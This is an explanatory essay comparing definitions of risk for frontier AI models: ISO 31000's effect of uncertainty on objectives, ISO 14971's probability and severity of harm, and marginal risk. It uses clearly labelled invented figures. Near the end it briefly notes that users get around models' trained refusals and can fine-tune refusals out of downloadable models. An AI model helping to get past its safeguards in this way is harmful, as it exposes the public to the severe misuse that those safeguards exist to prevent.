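# How risk is defined in frontier AI safety: effect of uncertainty, probability and severity of harm, and marginal risk

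## What is meant by the risk of an AI model?

Before an AI company releases a highly capable model, it usually tests whether the model could help someone do severe harm, for example by making it easier to build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. It must then decide whether the risk is acceptable. The people who make that decision and the outsiders who check it do not all mean the same thing by "risk". General managers, makers of medical devices and AI developers each define it differently, and a model that looks dangerous under one definition can look almost harmless under another.

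### Frontier models and safety frameworks

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. "General-purpose" means that its developer did not build it for one job. The same model may write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about virology, which makes its risks harder to specify than those of most products. The maker of an infusion pump can start by writing down what the pump is for and who will use it. A frontier model has no such fixed setting, as Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*. Their memo for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, compares the published policies of five AI developers with international standards for managing risk.

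A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for, at what thresholds, and what it does when a model reaches them. Existing standards gave developers limited help with these decisions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) observes that standards bodies wrote most AI-specific standards for narrow systems, before general-purpose models arrived. So companies wrote their own rules, many of them after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where governments and industry backed such policies through the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

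*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) is fairly critical of the twelve developers' frameworks it assesses. Many of the commitments are so vague that it is hard for an outsider to predict what a company will do or to check later whether it did what it promised. A company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would score 54%, three times the current median. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, NVIDIA and Cohere give weight to risks in particular fields of use as well as catastrophes, while xAI and Magic rely on numerical benchmarks more than most.

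### Hazard, harm, probability and severity

Much of the vocabulary comes from two standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, is their joint guide for people who write safety standards. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm.

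A hazard is something that can cause harm, as a can of petrol can cause a burn, though most cans never burn anyone. For an AI model, the hazard might be an ability to talk a novice through growing a dangerous virus, and the harm would be the illness and death that follow if somebody releases the virus. For that to happen, somebody has to want to do it, get access to the model, get the model to cooperate, succeed at the laboratory work and carry out the attack. Probability is how likely all of this is to happen, and severity is how bad the harm would be if it did.

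Standards often use "likelihood" where ordinary English would use "probability", because English speakers tend to hear "probability" as a mathematical term, while "likelihood" also covers a judgement in words. This explanation comes from a note in ISO's vocabulary of risk terms, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reproduces without changes. For frontier AI the two terms are close to interchangeable, though many of the estimates are judgements because there is no long record of AI-assisted catastrophes from which to count a frequency.

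A safeguard, which developers often call a "mitigation", is a measure that lowers the probability or severity of harm. For example, a developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, add a filter that blocks them before they reach the model, or release the model in stages so that the outside world has time to prepare. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place.

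Some risk always remains, so ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk "which is not tolerable". Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, given the current values of society. ISO/IEC also advise drafters of standards to avoid the word "safe" where they can, and to write "protective helmet" rather than "safety helmet", because readers are likely to take the word as an assurance that no risk remains. Similarly, an AI company's claim that its model is safe is only meaningful if the company has estimated the remaining risk and has a limit to compare it with.

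Developers nearly always express such limits as capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger further tests or safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 framework has two tiers, "High" and "Critical". Anthropic's 2025 framework has a scale of AI Safety Levels, which the company modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms.

A risk threshold, unlike a capability threshold, is a probability of harm of a given severity. In aviation, for example, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly safely must occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,155 years of continuous flight. Ziosi and colleagues give this figure as a contrast to the thresholds in safety frameworks, which they found tend to be verbal descriptions of a catastrophe to avoid. A capability threshold specifies when a developer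 should act, but does not by itself specify how much risk the developer has decided to accept.

### The order of work in risk management

Risk management follows much the same order in most standards, whatever the product. An organisation first decides what to assess and sets its risk criteria, which it will later use to judge whether a risk is acceptable. It then identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats the risks.

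Identifying risks means finding and describing what could go wrong, including the sources of harm, the events that might follow and their consequences. The standards treat this as an open search, while developers mostly start from a fixed list that usually includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research. A fixed list makes the work manageable, but dangers missing from it may get no further attention.

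Next, in the analysis step, the organisation works out how probable and how severe each risk is. ISO recommends a mix of techniques for events this uncertain, but developers rely mainly on one, model evaluation, which tests what a model can do. They sometimes add threat modelling, which means working through how a particular kind of attacker might use the model, but they seldom publish the results.

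Evaluating a risk means comparing the result of the analysis with the criteria and deciding whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the organisation treats it, which for an AI developer generally means adding safeguards or holding the model back. ISO's idea of treatment also includes knowingly keeping a risk or sharing it with somebody else, for instance through insurance, which changes who pays for a disaster but does not help the people caught in it. Ziosi and colleagues prefer the word "mitigation" in their 2026 paper to exclude these options.

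Under Guide 51, an organisation should assess the risk, reduce it, and reassess it until it is tolerable. Some developers do something similar. Under its 2025 framework, Microsoft compares the risk before and after safeguards and uses the result to help decide whether to release the model.

The word "evaluation" regularly causes confusion in this sequence. In the standards, "risk evaluation" is the step of comparing a risk with the criteria. A "model evaluation" is a test, and it belongs to the earlier analysis step. If a developer reports that its new model answers 60% of a set of hard virology questions correctly, that is the result of a model evaluation. To evaluate the risk, someone would still have to work out how many more attacks a model with that score would lead to, how bad those attacks would be, and how much of this is too much. Ziosi and colleagues found that safety frameworks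 tend to leave unclear how to get from a test result to a risk.

### Three definitions, mostly unstated

Part of the difficulty is that the passage from test result to risk depends on what risk is, and there are three main answers.

- In ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the general standard with the number ISO 31000, risk is the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect can be good or bad.
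- In ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), or ISO 14971, risk is the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm.
- Many AI developers work in practice with marginal risk, the difference between the risk with the model and the risk in a stated baseline, which is the situation without it.

The opposite of marginal risk is absolute risk, the total risk in the world from all sources once the model exists.

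ISO publishes two definitions of "risk" and does not regard this as a mistake. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of its vocabulary of risk terms includes a warning that risk management is specific to its application and that a discipline may need to replace the general terms with its own. This only works if each discipline makes clear which terms it has chosen.

Ziosi and colleagues reviewed the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta, and found that these tend to leave their definition of risk implicit. OpenAI was the exception, since it refers to marginal risk by name. The review found indirect signs of the same idea elsewhere. Microsoft, for instance, undertakes to apply safeguards so that "the marginal risks a model may pose are appropriately addressed", but readers have to infer from such phrases what the company is measuring.

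Without a stated definition of risk, it is hard to connect a capability threshold to any particular probability or severity of harm, or to compare thresholds with one another. For example, a reader of OpenAI's framework cannot tell whether a "High" rating for biological weapons represents the same amount of risk as a "High" rating for cyberattacks. The Oxford memo recommends that future standards for frontier AI require an explicit definition and, where that definition is marginal risk, an account of the baseline.

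This finding comes from a small sample of five frameworks, chosen because they were among the most established, not because they were the best or the worst. The memo relies on published documents and acknowledges that companies may settle some of these matters internally. Some of the documents have also changed since. METR's *Published company policies*, an index of such frameworks, now lists version 3.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, so the memo does not describe the current text of every framework. Still, outsiders have to judge a company by its published framework, and in 2025 they could not have learned from most of these documents what the company meant by risk.

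### An invented example

The differences between these definitions matter little if they all lead to the same decision. The easiest way to check is with a made-up example that uses simple numbers.

Suppose the only danger is an attack that would kill about 10,000 people. In a world without language models (AI models that read and write text), the chance of such an attack is 0.2% per year. With the models already on the market, the chance is 0.5%. A developer is about to release a new model, which will raise the chance to 0.6%.

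| Situation (all figures invented) | Chance per year of an attack that kills about 10,000 people |
|---|---|
| A world without language models | 0.2% |
| With the models already on the market | 0.5% |
| With the new model released as well | 0.6% |

At a constant 0.2% chance per year, such an attack would happen once every 500 years on average. At 0.5%, it would happen once every 200 years, and at 0.6%, about once every 167 years. The three rows differ in probability but not in severity.

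Real estimates are far less exact than these, and people who agree on a definition of risk can still disagree for years about the evidence. In this example, everyone knows and accepts the three numbers, so any remaining dispute must be about what "risk" means. The developer now has to tell the public how risky its new model is.

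## What does ISO 31000 mean by the effect of uncertainty on objectives?

ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", so a developer has to settle its objectives before it can identify its risks. The definition does not mention death, injury or damage. A model that might help someone kill 10,000 people, or one that might sell badly, is a risk in this sense if that outcome would affect an objective.

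### What the five words mean

A note in ISO 31000 defines an "effect" as a deviation from the expected, which can be positive, negative or both. If a carmaker expects to sell 1,000 cars but could sell anywhere from 800 to 1,300, its risk includes both the possible shortfall and the possible surplus. An event can also be something expected that does not happen, such as a steel delivery that never arrives.

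The 2018 edition does not define "uncertainty", though ISO does so elsewhere. *Risk*, a glossary entry by the European Union Agency for Railways, reproduces a note that describes uncertainty as a partial or complete lack of information about an event, its consequence or its likelihood. This definition suits frontier AI rather well, because a developer may have little idea how probable an attack is, and under it that ignorance is a reason to look for a risk rather than omit it.

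The hardest part of the definition to interpret is "objectives". ISO published a vocabulary, ISO Guide 73, alongside the first edition of the standard. Its entry for risk, reproduced in InterPARES Trust's *ISO 73, 2009*, includes financial, health and safety, and environmental goals as examples of objectives, which may apply to a whole organisation or to a single product. ISO left these examples out of the 2018 edition of the standard.

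The scope of ISO 31000 indicates that the objectives in its definition of risk are an organisation's, because the standard gives guidelines on managing the risks that organisations face. The current vocabulary, ISO 31073, which the Italian standards body UNI reproduces, has the same scope and the same definition of risk. But the risks an organisation faces are not the same as the risks it creates. A chemical plant, for example, faces the risk of losing its licence and creates the risk that its neighbours will breathe chlorine.

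Grant Purdy, one of the standard's principal authors, later recalled that the drafting group took objectives to be "the highest level rationale for the organisation to exist", as quoted in *Hazard, risk, and uncertainty*, a chapter of a New Zealand textbook on workplace safety. On this reading, the developer should start from the reason the company exists, not from its quarterly sales target. Some people found the definition unclear, so the group added five notes, which ISO cut to three in 2018. The remaining notes still allow objectives at different levels, so a company that assesses a product against a sales target isn't breaking any rule.

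### Why ISO gave up the chance of loss

Before ISO 31000 appeared in 2009, risk managers commonly understood risk as the chance or probability of loss. The Australian and New Zealand standard AS/NZS 4360, which ISO's working group used as its first draft, had already moved away from this somewhat. Its 2004 edition defined risk as the chance of something happening that would have an impact on objectives. ISO 31000 kept the reference to objectives but defined risk as the effect of uncertainty on them. The preface to Standards Australia and Standards New Zealand's *AS/NZS ISO 31000:2009* (2009) lists the new definition first among its changes and adds that the process for managing risk is identical to the old one.

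The main reason for the change was to give everyone the same vocabulary. Kevin Knight, who convened the working group, told an insurance trade publication that the industry's use of different terms, processes and definitions was "a scandal just waiting to happen". Insurance News' *Australia, NZ inspire new global risk standard* reports that experts from 28 countries worked on the standard for four years.

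"Chance of loss" would not suit every field that manages risk. An investor who buys shares takes a risk that can turn out well or badly. A project manager may finish late or early because of the same uncertainty about the weather or the suppliers. A safety engineer has little use for the idea of a positive risk, because the best possible outcome is that nobody gets hurt. "Objectives" can cover a return on capital, a completion date and a year without accidents. ISO gave a similar reason in the final draft of its 2022 vocabulary, saying that organisations increasingly use risk management to pursue opportunities as well as to deal with threats.

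ISO (2009) described the first edition of ISO 31000 as a support for standards on particular risks or sectors, not a replacement for them, and said it was not intended to make risk management uniform across organisations. An AI company can therefore follow ISO 31000 fully and still need another standard on how to protect the public.

### The definition in AI standards

Three widely used documents carry ISO's approach into AI.

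ISO/IEC 23894:2023 gives guidance on managing AI risk and follows broadly the same sequence of steps as ISO 31000. Ziosi and colleagues note that ISO/IEC 23894's list of stakeholders includes customers, suppliers, civil society organisations, affected communities and society at large.

ISO/IEC 42001:2023 is a standard for management systems, meaning the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation runs its AI work. It follows ISO's common template for such standards, which defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty" and leaves out objectives. Elsewhere, ISO/IEC 42001 lists possible objectives for an organisation to consider. According to Ziosi and colleagues, these range from accountability and transparency to having enough AI expertise.

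The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adapts its account of risk from ISO 31000 but departs further from it, describing risk as a composite of the probability of an event and the magnitude of its consequences. Under this description, the risk from the invented model depends on the 0.6% probability and the 10,000 deaths, regardless of the developer's objectives. NIST also asks organisations to map impacts on individuals, communities and society.

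So an AI company can cite all three documents and still choose between two accounts of risk. The wide lists of stakeholders make this less serious, because they at least direct the company's attention to outsiders. But Ziosi and colleagues find that the frameworks do not specify which aspects of people's lives to assess, such as well-being, privacy or safety, and that methods for involving the people affected remain limited or little used.

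ISO is revising the parent standard, ISO 31000. It lists the third edition as a committee draft, an early version open to comment within the committee, and Serbia's standards institute gives 1 March 2026 as the end of the comment period. The 2018 text remains in force until ISO publishes the new edition. According to ISO, the responsible committee also has a group on societal risk management. The definition of risk has stayed the same through every revision since 2009.

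### The example model on a company's risk register

Suppose the developer of the invented model has one objective, to earn $1 billion from it in the first year, and lists what might cause the result to differ from the plan. One possibility is an attack that investigators trace to the model, which would cost the developer the whole year's revenue. To keep the sums simple, suppose investigators would trace an attack to the model exactly when the model made the attack possible. The model raises the yearly chance of an attack from 0.5% to 0.6%, so the yearly chance of a traced attack is 0.1%.

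| Uncertain event (all figures invented) | Chance in the year | Effect on revenue | Chance times effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The launch slips by three months | 20% | −$250 million | −$50 million |
| A large customer signs up unexpectedly | 10% | +$300 million | +$30 million |
| Investigators trace an attack to the model | 0.1% | −$1 billion | −$1 million |

On this list, the late launch is fifty times as important as the attack. Even if lawsuits and fines raised the cost of an attack to $20 billion, the attack's figure would be $20 million, less than half the figure for the delay. The 10,000 deaths are not in the table and count only through their effect on revenue. If the attackers hid the evidence well enough, the attack's row would disappear, even though just as many people would die.

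The example follows the definitions in ISO 31000, although real companies are not this callous and most would have more than one objective. The standard defines a consequence as the outcome of an event "affecting objectives", so an outcome that affects no objective is not a consequence, however terrible it is.

Some common ways of setting limits have the same problem. Ziosi and colleagues mention risk-bearing capacity, which is the amount of risk an organisation can take on without endangering its stability or long-term goals. A developer with large cash reserves has a high capacity in this sense, but the reserves don't make its model any safer for the people who might die in an attack.

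ISO 31000's definition of risk does not include the word "organisation", so one could read it as covering anyone's objectives, not only the company's. These could include the objective of a city's residents to stay alive. The standard also defines a stakeholder as anyone who can affect a decision, be affected by it or believe themselves to be affected, which includes potential victims. It recommends involving stakeholders so that the organisation can consider their knowledge and views.

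The rest of the text, however, suggests that the objectives are the organisation's own. The introduction is about organisations that are uncertain whether they will achieve "their objectives", and one task of an organisation's oversight bodies is to ensure that risks are appropriate in the context of its objectives. The organisation hears from outsiders but decides what to do with the information. The deaths of outsiders enter the assessment if the organisation has made their safety an objective, if the law or a public commitment obliges it to protect them, or if their deaths would harm the organisation.

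Because the definition also covers benefits, safety tests can themselves be a source of risk. Suppose the developer also wants to speed up medicine, and expects the new model to help a laboratory finish a vaccine a year early. If the company holds the model back for more safety tests, the vaccine comes later than expected, which sets back that objective.

This is partly a strength of ISO 31000. People who die because a vaccine came late have lost as much as people who die in an attack, and a definition that covers only harm from using the model would tend to leave out the first group. But ISO 31000's definition also counts late revenue, which is another reason to release early, and nothing in the definition distinguishes a benefit to patients from a benefit to shareholders.

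### Is the definition too vague to use?

Risk scholars began to object almost as soon as the standard came out. One of the sharpest objections concerns the word "expected". Leitch pointed out in 2010 that the expected result could be an original best guess, somebody's personal opinion or the output of a statistical model, and that the deviation will be different in each case (reported in Leybourne, 2011, *Steve Leybourne’s reflections on David Hillson’s Risk Doctor briefing*).

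The example shows how much this matters. With the new model released, the chance of an attack is 0.6% per year. A best guess for next year is that no attack will happen, so an attack would be a deviation of 10,000 deaths, and a quiet year would be no deviation at all. The statistical expectation is 0.6% of 10,000, or 60 deaths. Measured from there, an attack is a negative deviation of 9,940 deaths, and a quiet year is a positive deviation of 60 lives, although nothing has happened. If the developer then averages the deviations, it gets

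0.006 × (−9,940) + 0.994 × 60 = −59.64 + 59.64 = 0.

If "expected" in ISO's definition means the statistical average, the average deviation from it is zero for any model, because the deviations cancel out. A developer using this reading therefore has to measure something else, such as how widely the outcomes spread, and ISO's definition does not specify what.

David Hillson, a specialist in project risk, objects in Risk Doctor (2020), his series of briefings, that if risk is the effect, then delays, overspending and accidents are themselves risks. In ordinary usage they are what happens when a risk comes true. For the invented model, the deaths would be the risk, and the possibility of an attack would be just its source. Leybourne allows that this might be only semantics, since project managers have always considered both the uncertainty and the effect. That seems right for project managers,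 but it is less clear for an AI developer, who has to explain to the public whether a "risk" is something that could happen or something that has happened.

The most persistent critic is Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher. Aven (2011), in *On the new ISO guide on risk management terminology*, argues that Guide 73 fails to provide consistent and meaningful definitions of many key concepts, chiefly risk but also probability and hazard. Aven and Aven (2011), in *On how to understand and express enterprise risk*, question whether risk should be based on defined objectives at all. This objection is reasonable, because someone who lives below a weak dam is at risk whether or not anyone has stated an objective about it.

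Eight years later, the criticism had widened from the wording of ISO 31000 to the influence of standards themselves. Aven and Ylönen (2019), in *The strong power of standards in the safety and risk fields*, conclude that relying on standards such as ISO 31000 seriously threatens progress in these fields, and call for broader and more scientific forums to guide practice.

In *ISO 31000*, a blog post about the standard, John Adams tried to measure the standard's vagueness by counting words that readers can interpret as they like, such as "appropriate", "effective" and "relevant". He found 105 in 26 pages. The count is partly a joke, and many official documents would probably do as badly, but a developer that promises "appropriate" safeguards still leaves a lot open to interpretation.

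Purdy (2010) defended the standard on practical grounds in *ISO 31000:2009*. He presented it as the result of seven drafts and input from hundreds of professionals, and as the beginning of an effort to resolve the many inconsistencies between existing definitions. He conceded that people with specialised vocabularies would have to adapt, but argued that compromise is inevitable in standardisation. Two years later he replied to Adams in "Never perfect, but inclusionary, practical and widely accepted". In *Is ISO 31000 fit for purpose?*, Adams (2012) wrote that the reply mostly explained and excused the standard's imperfections.

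ISO 31000 is widely accepted. Leybourne counted at least 25 countries that had adopted it as their de facto standard by 2011, and he saw no realistic alternative to using its terms. A shared term is useful to a company that has to discuss currency losses, late projects and accidents in the same meeting, although wide adoption does not make a definition clear.

The objection that nobody can measure risk in ISO's sense also has a partial answer. Another note in ISO 31000 explains that organisations usually express risk in terms of its sources, potential events, their consequences and their likelihood. *Hazard, risk, and uncertainty* accordingly treats the effect on objectives as the risk itself, and likelihood and consequences as a way of measuring it. On this reading, ISO measures risk by probability and consequence, which is where NIST starts. ISO's definition then mainly adds a rule about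 which consequences to consider, which is the contentious part for a frontier developer.

### Adopting public safety as an objective

A defender of ISO 31000 could reply that if the deaths of outsiders are missing from the company's list, the company can make public safety one of its objectives.

The standard permits a developer to adopt safety objectives. Guide 73 named health and safety among its examples of objectives, and safety engineers routinely set such goals. Ziosi and colleagues quote one, that no single failure shall cause loss of life. If the developer adopts the objective that nobody should die in an attack its model made possible, the 10,000 deaths, previously absent from its list of risks, move to the top. This reply is strongest on Purdy's own reading of the definition, if the company really does exist to benefit the public.

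The ISO 31000 definition is harder to apply when objectives conflict. Suppose our developer now wants both $1 billion and no deaths, and releasing the model helps with the first but endangers the second. The definition gives no way to weigh one against the other. Ziosi and colleagues list this as an open problem in the field, since a frontier AI company has multiple objectives, which may conflict and can change as its models improve. A company under commercial pressure can keep safety as an objective but give it a little less weight each year, and an outsider reading its risk assessment may never notice.

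Rio Tinto's *Risk management standard* offers a useful comparison from mining, an industry with a long history of fatal accidents. The company defines its risk appetite as the risk it is willing to take on to meet its objectives, within its values and the law. It has a separate requirement for health and safety risks, which must be managed to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" rather than simply weighed against commercial objectives. ISO 31000 allows such a rule, because each organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but does not require one.

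ISO 45001, ISO's 2018 standard for occupational health and safety, includes the general definition of risk as the "effect of uncertainty" but adds a separate definition of occupational health and safety risk, which combines the likelihood of a hazardous event or exposure with the severity of the injury or illness it can cause. *Hazard, risk, and uncertainty* criticises the two definitions as inconsistent. In practice, though, the second ensures that injuries to workers count as harm regardless of how they affect the company's plans.

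The company's management also chose the adopted objective and can revise it, and the people it protects have no say unless a law or a contract gives them one. The textbook cites the psychologist Paul Slovic's remark that controlling the definition of risk is "an exercise in power". Here that power is considerable, because whoever sets the objectives decides whose deaths count as a consequence. Ziosi and colleagues took the stages of their analysis from ISO 31000 but gave priority to ISO/IEC Guide 51 for the content, on the grounds that protecting human life comes first in frontier AI.

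## What does ISO 14971 mean by the probability and severity of harm?

In ISO 14971, risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. An injury counts as harm whether or not the manufacturer has an objective related to it. The standard does not cover business risk, so a manufacturer's lost revenue is not a risk in this sense.

ISO 14971's definition of risk is the same as the one in ISO/IEC Guide 51, though the current edition takes it from ISO/IEC Guide 63, a similar guide for medical devices. According to a note in Guide 51, the probability of harm includes people's exposure to the danger and their chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. A product's failure rate is therefore only part of that probability.

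ISO 14971 was developed because the European directives of the 1990s required makers of medical devices to analyse risks but gave little guidance on which remaining risks were acceptable. The first edition, published in 2000, covered risk management from the first analysis to monitoring after sale. The third edition dates from 2019, and ISO confirmed it without changes in March 2025.

### From hazard to harm

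A manufacturer starts by writing down the device's intended use, including the patients, the users, the setting and how the device works. Next, it lists the features that could affect safety. Then it looks for hazards, both when the device works normally and when something goes wrong, and traces how each hazard could lead to harm.

ISO 14971 puts a stage called the hazardous situation between hazard and harm. In this stage, people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard. The table shows the full chain for two hypothetical products, a hospital pump that gives patients morphine after surgery and a frontier model with a good knowledge of virology.

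| Stage | Morphine pump | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The pump holds enough morphine to kill | The model can guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus |
| Sequence of events | A valve jams open | Somebody gets the model's help, grows the virus and releases it |
| Hazardous situation | Morphine flows into a patient too fast | People are exposed to the virus |
| Harm | The patient stops breathing | People fall ill and die |

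A full pump in a locked cupboard is a hazard but not a hazardous situation, because nobody is attached to it. The same hazard can also lead to harm in several ways. For example, a nurse might type in the wrong dose even when the valve works properly. Jos van Vroonhoven, who led the working group that wrote the standard's third edition, advises manufacturers in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971* to assess such cases as separate risks.

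### Splitting the probability in two

The probability of harm is difficult to estimate directly, so manufacturers often split it into two parts. P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation arises, and P2 is the probability that the situation, once it has arisen, leads to harm. Van Vroonhoven notes that the split is helpful but not mandatory.

Suppose morphine flows too fast in 1 of every 1,000 treatments, and 1 in 50 of those patients is injured before a nurse notices. Then

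P = P1 × P2 = 1/1,000 × 1/50 = 1/50,000.

In a group of hospitals that gives 200,000 treatments a year, morphine would flow too fast about 200 times and injure four patients.

The split shows which probability each safeguard lowers. A better valve lowers P1. An alarm lowers P2, because a nurse arrives sooner after a jam. If the alarm prevents nine out of ten injuries, P2 falls to 1 in 500 and the hospitals can expect two injuries every five years instead of four every year.

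A probability also needs a unit. Manufacturers may state it per use, per procedure, per device, per hour or within a population. If the 1 in 50,000 were a probability per hour and each treatment lasted two days, the probability per treatment would be about 1 in 1,000. For a frontier model, the unit might be a conversation, a user or a year, and a probability that is tiny per conversation can be large per year if the model has hundreds of millions of users.

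One situation can lead to harms of different severity. If 1 in 2,000 of the patients who receive morphine too fast dies, the probability of death is 1 in 2 million per treatment. The manufacturer has two risks to assess, a fairly rare injury and a very rare death. Van Vroonhoven warns against looking only at the worst case, because a milder harm that happens more often can be the greater risk. ISO defines risk as a "combination" of probability and severity, but this does not require multiplying them to get an expected loss, and many manufacturers report the two side by side.

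### When is a risk acceptable?

ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify what level is acceptable. The manufacturer's top management decides how to set these criteria, taking into account the law, relevant standards, the state of the art and stakeholders' concerns. The manufacturer records them in the device's risk management plan before estimating the risks, which makes it harder to loosen the criteria after an unfavourable result.

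Many companies use a chart with levels of probability down the side and levels of severity along the top. In van Vroonhoven's example, the probabilities run from "improbable" to "frequent" and the severities from "minor" to "fatal". Each cell falls into one of three zones: negligible risks, risks the company should try to reduce further, and unacceptable risks. He stresses that the chart alone is not enough, because some countries' laws require manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible, even those that already look small.

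If a risk is too high, the manufacturer has to add safeguards in a set order of preference. The best option is to remove the danger through design, for instance with a pump that cannot physically deliver a fatal dose. Protective measures such as alarms and barriers come next. Warnings and instructions come last, because they only work if somebody reads and follows them.

The manufacturer then estimates the residual risk and compares it with the criteria again. If it is still too high and no further reduction is practicable, the manufacturer may weigh it against the benefits of the device. If the benefits do not outweigh the risk, the manufacturer can change the device or narrow its intended use, for example by excluding children. Van Vroonhoven writes that otherwise "development must be abandoned".

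Even if each risk is acceptable on its own, the manufacturer must judge the overall residual risk, since many small risks can add up to a large one. In the 2019 edition, the manufacturer weighs all the residual risks together against the benefits of the intended use. It must also tell users about significant residual risks, so that a doctor can choose a different device for a particular patient.

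In ISO 14971, "benefit" covers improvements to an individual's health, to patient management or to public health. It doesn't include the manufacturer's profits, so a company can't use strong sales to justify a dangerous pump.

### Probabilities that nobody can estimate

The valve in the example wears out, so a manufacturer can run a few thousand valves until they jam and count the failures. Software doesn't wear out, but a mistake in it is present in every copy, and each copy will fail whenever the conditions that trigger the mistake occur. Engineers call this a systematic fault. Its probability is very hard to estimate, because a manufacturer that knew where the mistake was would correct it.

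Under clause 5.5 of ISO 14971, a manufacturer that cannot estimate the probability of harm must list the possible consequences and use that list when it evaluates and controls the risk. The official guidance, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices — Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971* (2023), has one clause on such risks and others on systematic faults and security vulnerabilities.

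Where the possible harm is serious, device makers usually assume a reasonable worst case. For software, this often means setting the probability of failure at 1. Suppose a software error, not a jammed valve, could make the morphine flow too fast. If the manufacturer treats the error as certain, the probability of injury rises from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 50 per treatment. Nobody believes the pump will really fail every time. But the assumption stops the manufacturer from relying on the software, and pushes it to add something independent. A mechanical limiter that fails once in 10,000 treatments would bring the probability of injury down to

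1 × 1/10,000 × 1/50 = 1/500,000.

So the lack of a probability estimate does not justify treating the risk as zero. In product safety, it tends to make the requirements stricter.

Frontier developers could use the same approach. If a developer does not know how likely someone is to trick its model into answering a dangerous question, it could assume that somebody will. It would then have to show that its other safeguards, such as monitoring accounts and banning suspicious users, are enough.

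Capability thresholds already work a little like this, because the developer acts on what the model can do without first estimating the probability of an attack. But device makers state the probability they have assumed and the harm they have in mind, while Ziosi and colleagues found that developers rarely state either for the thresholds in their safety frameworks. If a developer set the probability of every step in the chain at 1, however, every model with a dangerous ability would be unacceptable, and probability would no longer affect the assessment.

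### How well does the method fit frontier models?

A manufacturer can limit its search for hazards to the device's intended use and foreseeable misuse. Since a frontier model has no single intended use, its developer would have to search through nearly everything people do with text and software. Ziosi and colleagues suggest some partial substitutes. A developer that uses a model inside its own company knows the setting well. It can learn how outside customers use the model through contracts or by monitoring after release, though monitoring comes too late to prevent a catastrophe in the first week.

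On paper, ISO 14971 covers deliberate misuse. Manufacturers must consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use that the manufacturer did not intend but that results from readily predictable human behaviour, and ISO specifies that the user's misuse can be intentional. Van Vroonhoven writes that manufacturers usually leave out sabotage because they cannot reasonably foresee it, but that this is not a fixed rule, since a company can foresee hacking, which is a form of sabotage. Frontier developers list misuse for biological weapons in their own safety frameworks, so they can hardly claim that it is unforeseeable.

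However, it is easier to foresee an attack than to estimate its probability. Unlike a mechanical fault such as a jammed valve, an attacker looks for weak safeguards, tries again after failing and shares what works with others. The probability of getting past a safeguard can therefore rise after the developer has measured it, even if the model stays the same.

Attackers also affect which version of the product a developer should assess. If a safeguard is always part of a device's design, van Vroonhoven discourages manufacturers from estimating the risk without it, because the device will never exist in that form. This makes sense for a pump with a built-in limiter, but people can sometimes use a frontier model without its safeguards. Users have repeatedly found ways around the refusals that developers train into their models, and anyone who can download a model may be able to train the refusals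 out.

Manufacturers can also reuse the analysis of a similar older device, but ISO 14971 requires them to examine systematically how the differences could affect hazardous situations. Some AI developers make similar comparisons. Meta uses comparable models to decide which tests to run, and Anthropic's 2025 framework includes a check of whether a model is notably more capable than earlier ones. Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether the companies examine the differences as ISO 14971 requires. The comparison is also weaker for AI, because developers release a new frontier model because it can do things the old one could not, and a clean record for the old model is little evidence about the new abilities.

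Weighing benefits against risks is the step that fits frontier AI least well. A patient with a morphine pump bears most of the risk and gets most of the benefit, and a doctor can discuss both with them, but someone who dies in an attack with an engineered virus may never have used the model that helped the attacker. A developer that borrowed this step would also have to decide which benefits count, because ISO's definition of benefit covers health and most uses of a frontier model have nothing to do with health.

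Despite these problems, the definition is usable for the invented model from the earlier sections. The severity is 10,000 deaths, whatever the developer's objectives are. The probability is harder to determine, because the chance of an attack in a year is 0.6% once the model is released, but some of those attackers would use another model or none at all. If attackers used the new model only for attacks they could not carry out without it, the probability of an attack with its help would be 0.1%. If they always used it, the probability would be 0.6%. ISO 14971 contains no instruction to subtract the attacks that would have happened anyway.

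Suppose the developer's criteria allow an event of this size with a probability of at most 0.01% per year. The model exceeds this limit at either figure, so the developer would have to cut the probability by a factor of between 10 and 60 before release, or show that the benefits outweigh the risk. But if the new safeguards sent some attackers back to older models, the developer's estimate of the risk would fall by more than the actual risk to the public.

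### What ISO has adapted for machine learning

The committee behind ISO 14971 has written guidance, ISO/TS 24971-2, for devices that use machine learning. The final draft (ISO, 2026) notes that ISO's general AI standards define risk in terms of objectives, a definition it calls useful for organisational or business risk management, while the healthcare sector uses the definition in ISO 14971. The guidance keeps the ISO 14971 definition and adds no new process or requirements.

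It mainly adds a better idea of what can go wrong. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), a review by a testing and certification organisation, identifies a table of hazards as the most practically valuable part. The table traces problems such as poor data, bias and users' excessive trust in a device to the harm they could cause, and lists possible safeguards. The document also includes a six-level scale of autonomy, from manual support to full autonomy with continuous learning.

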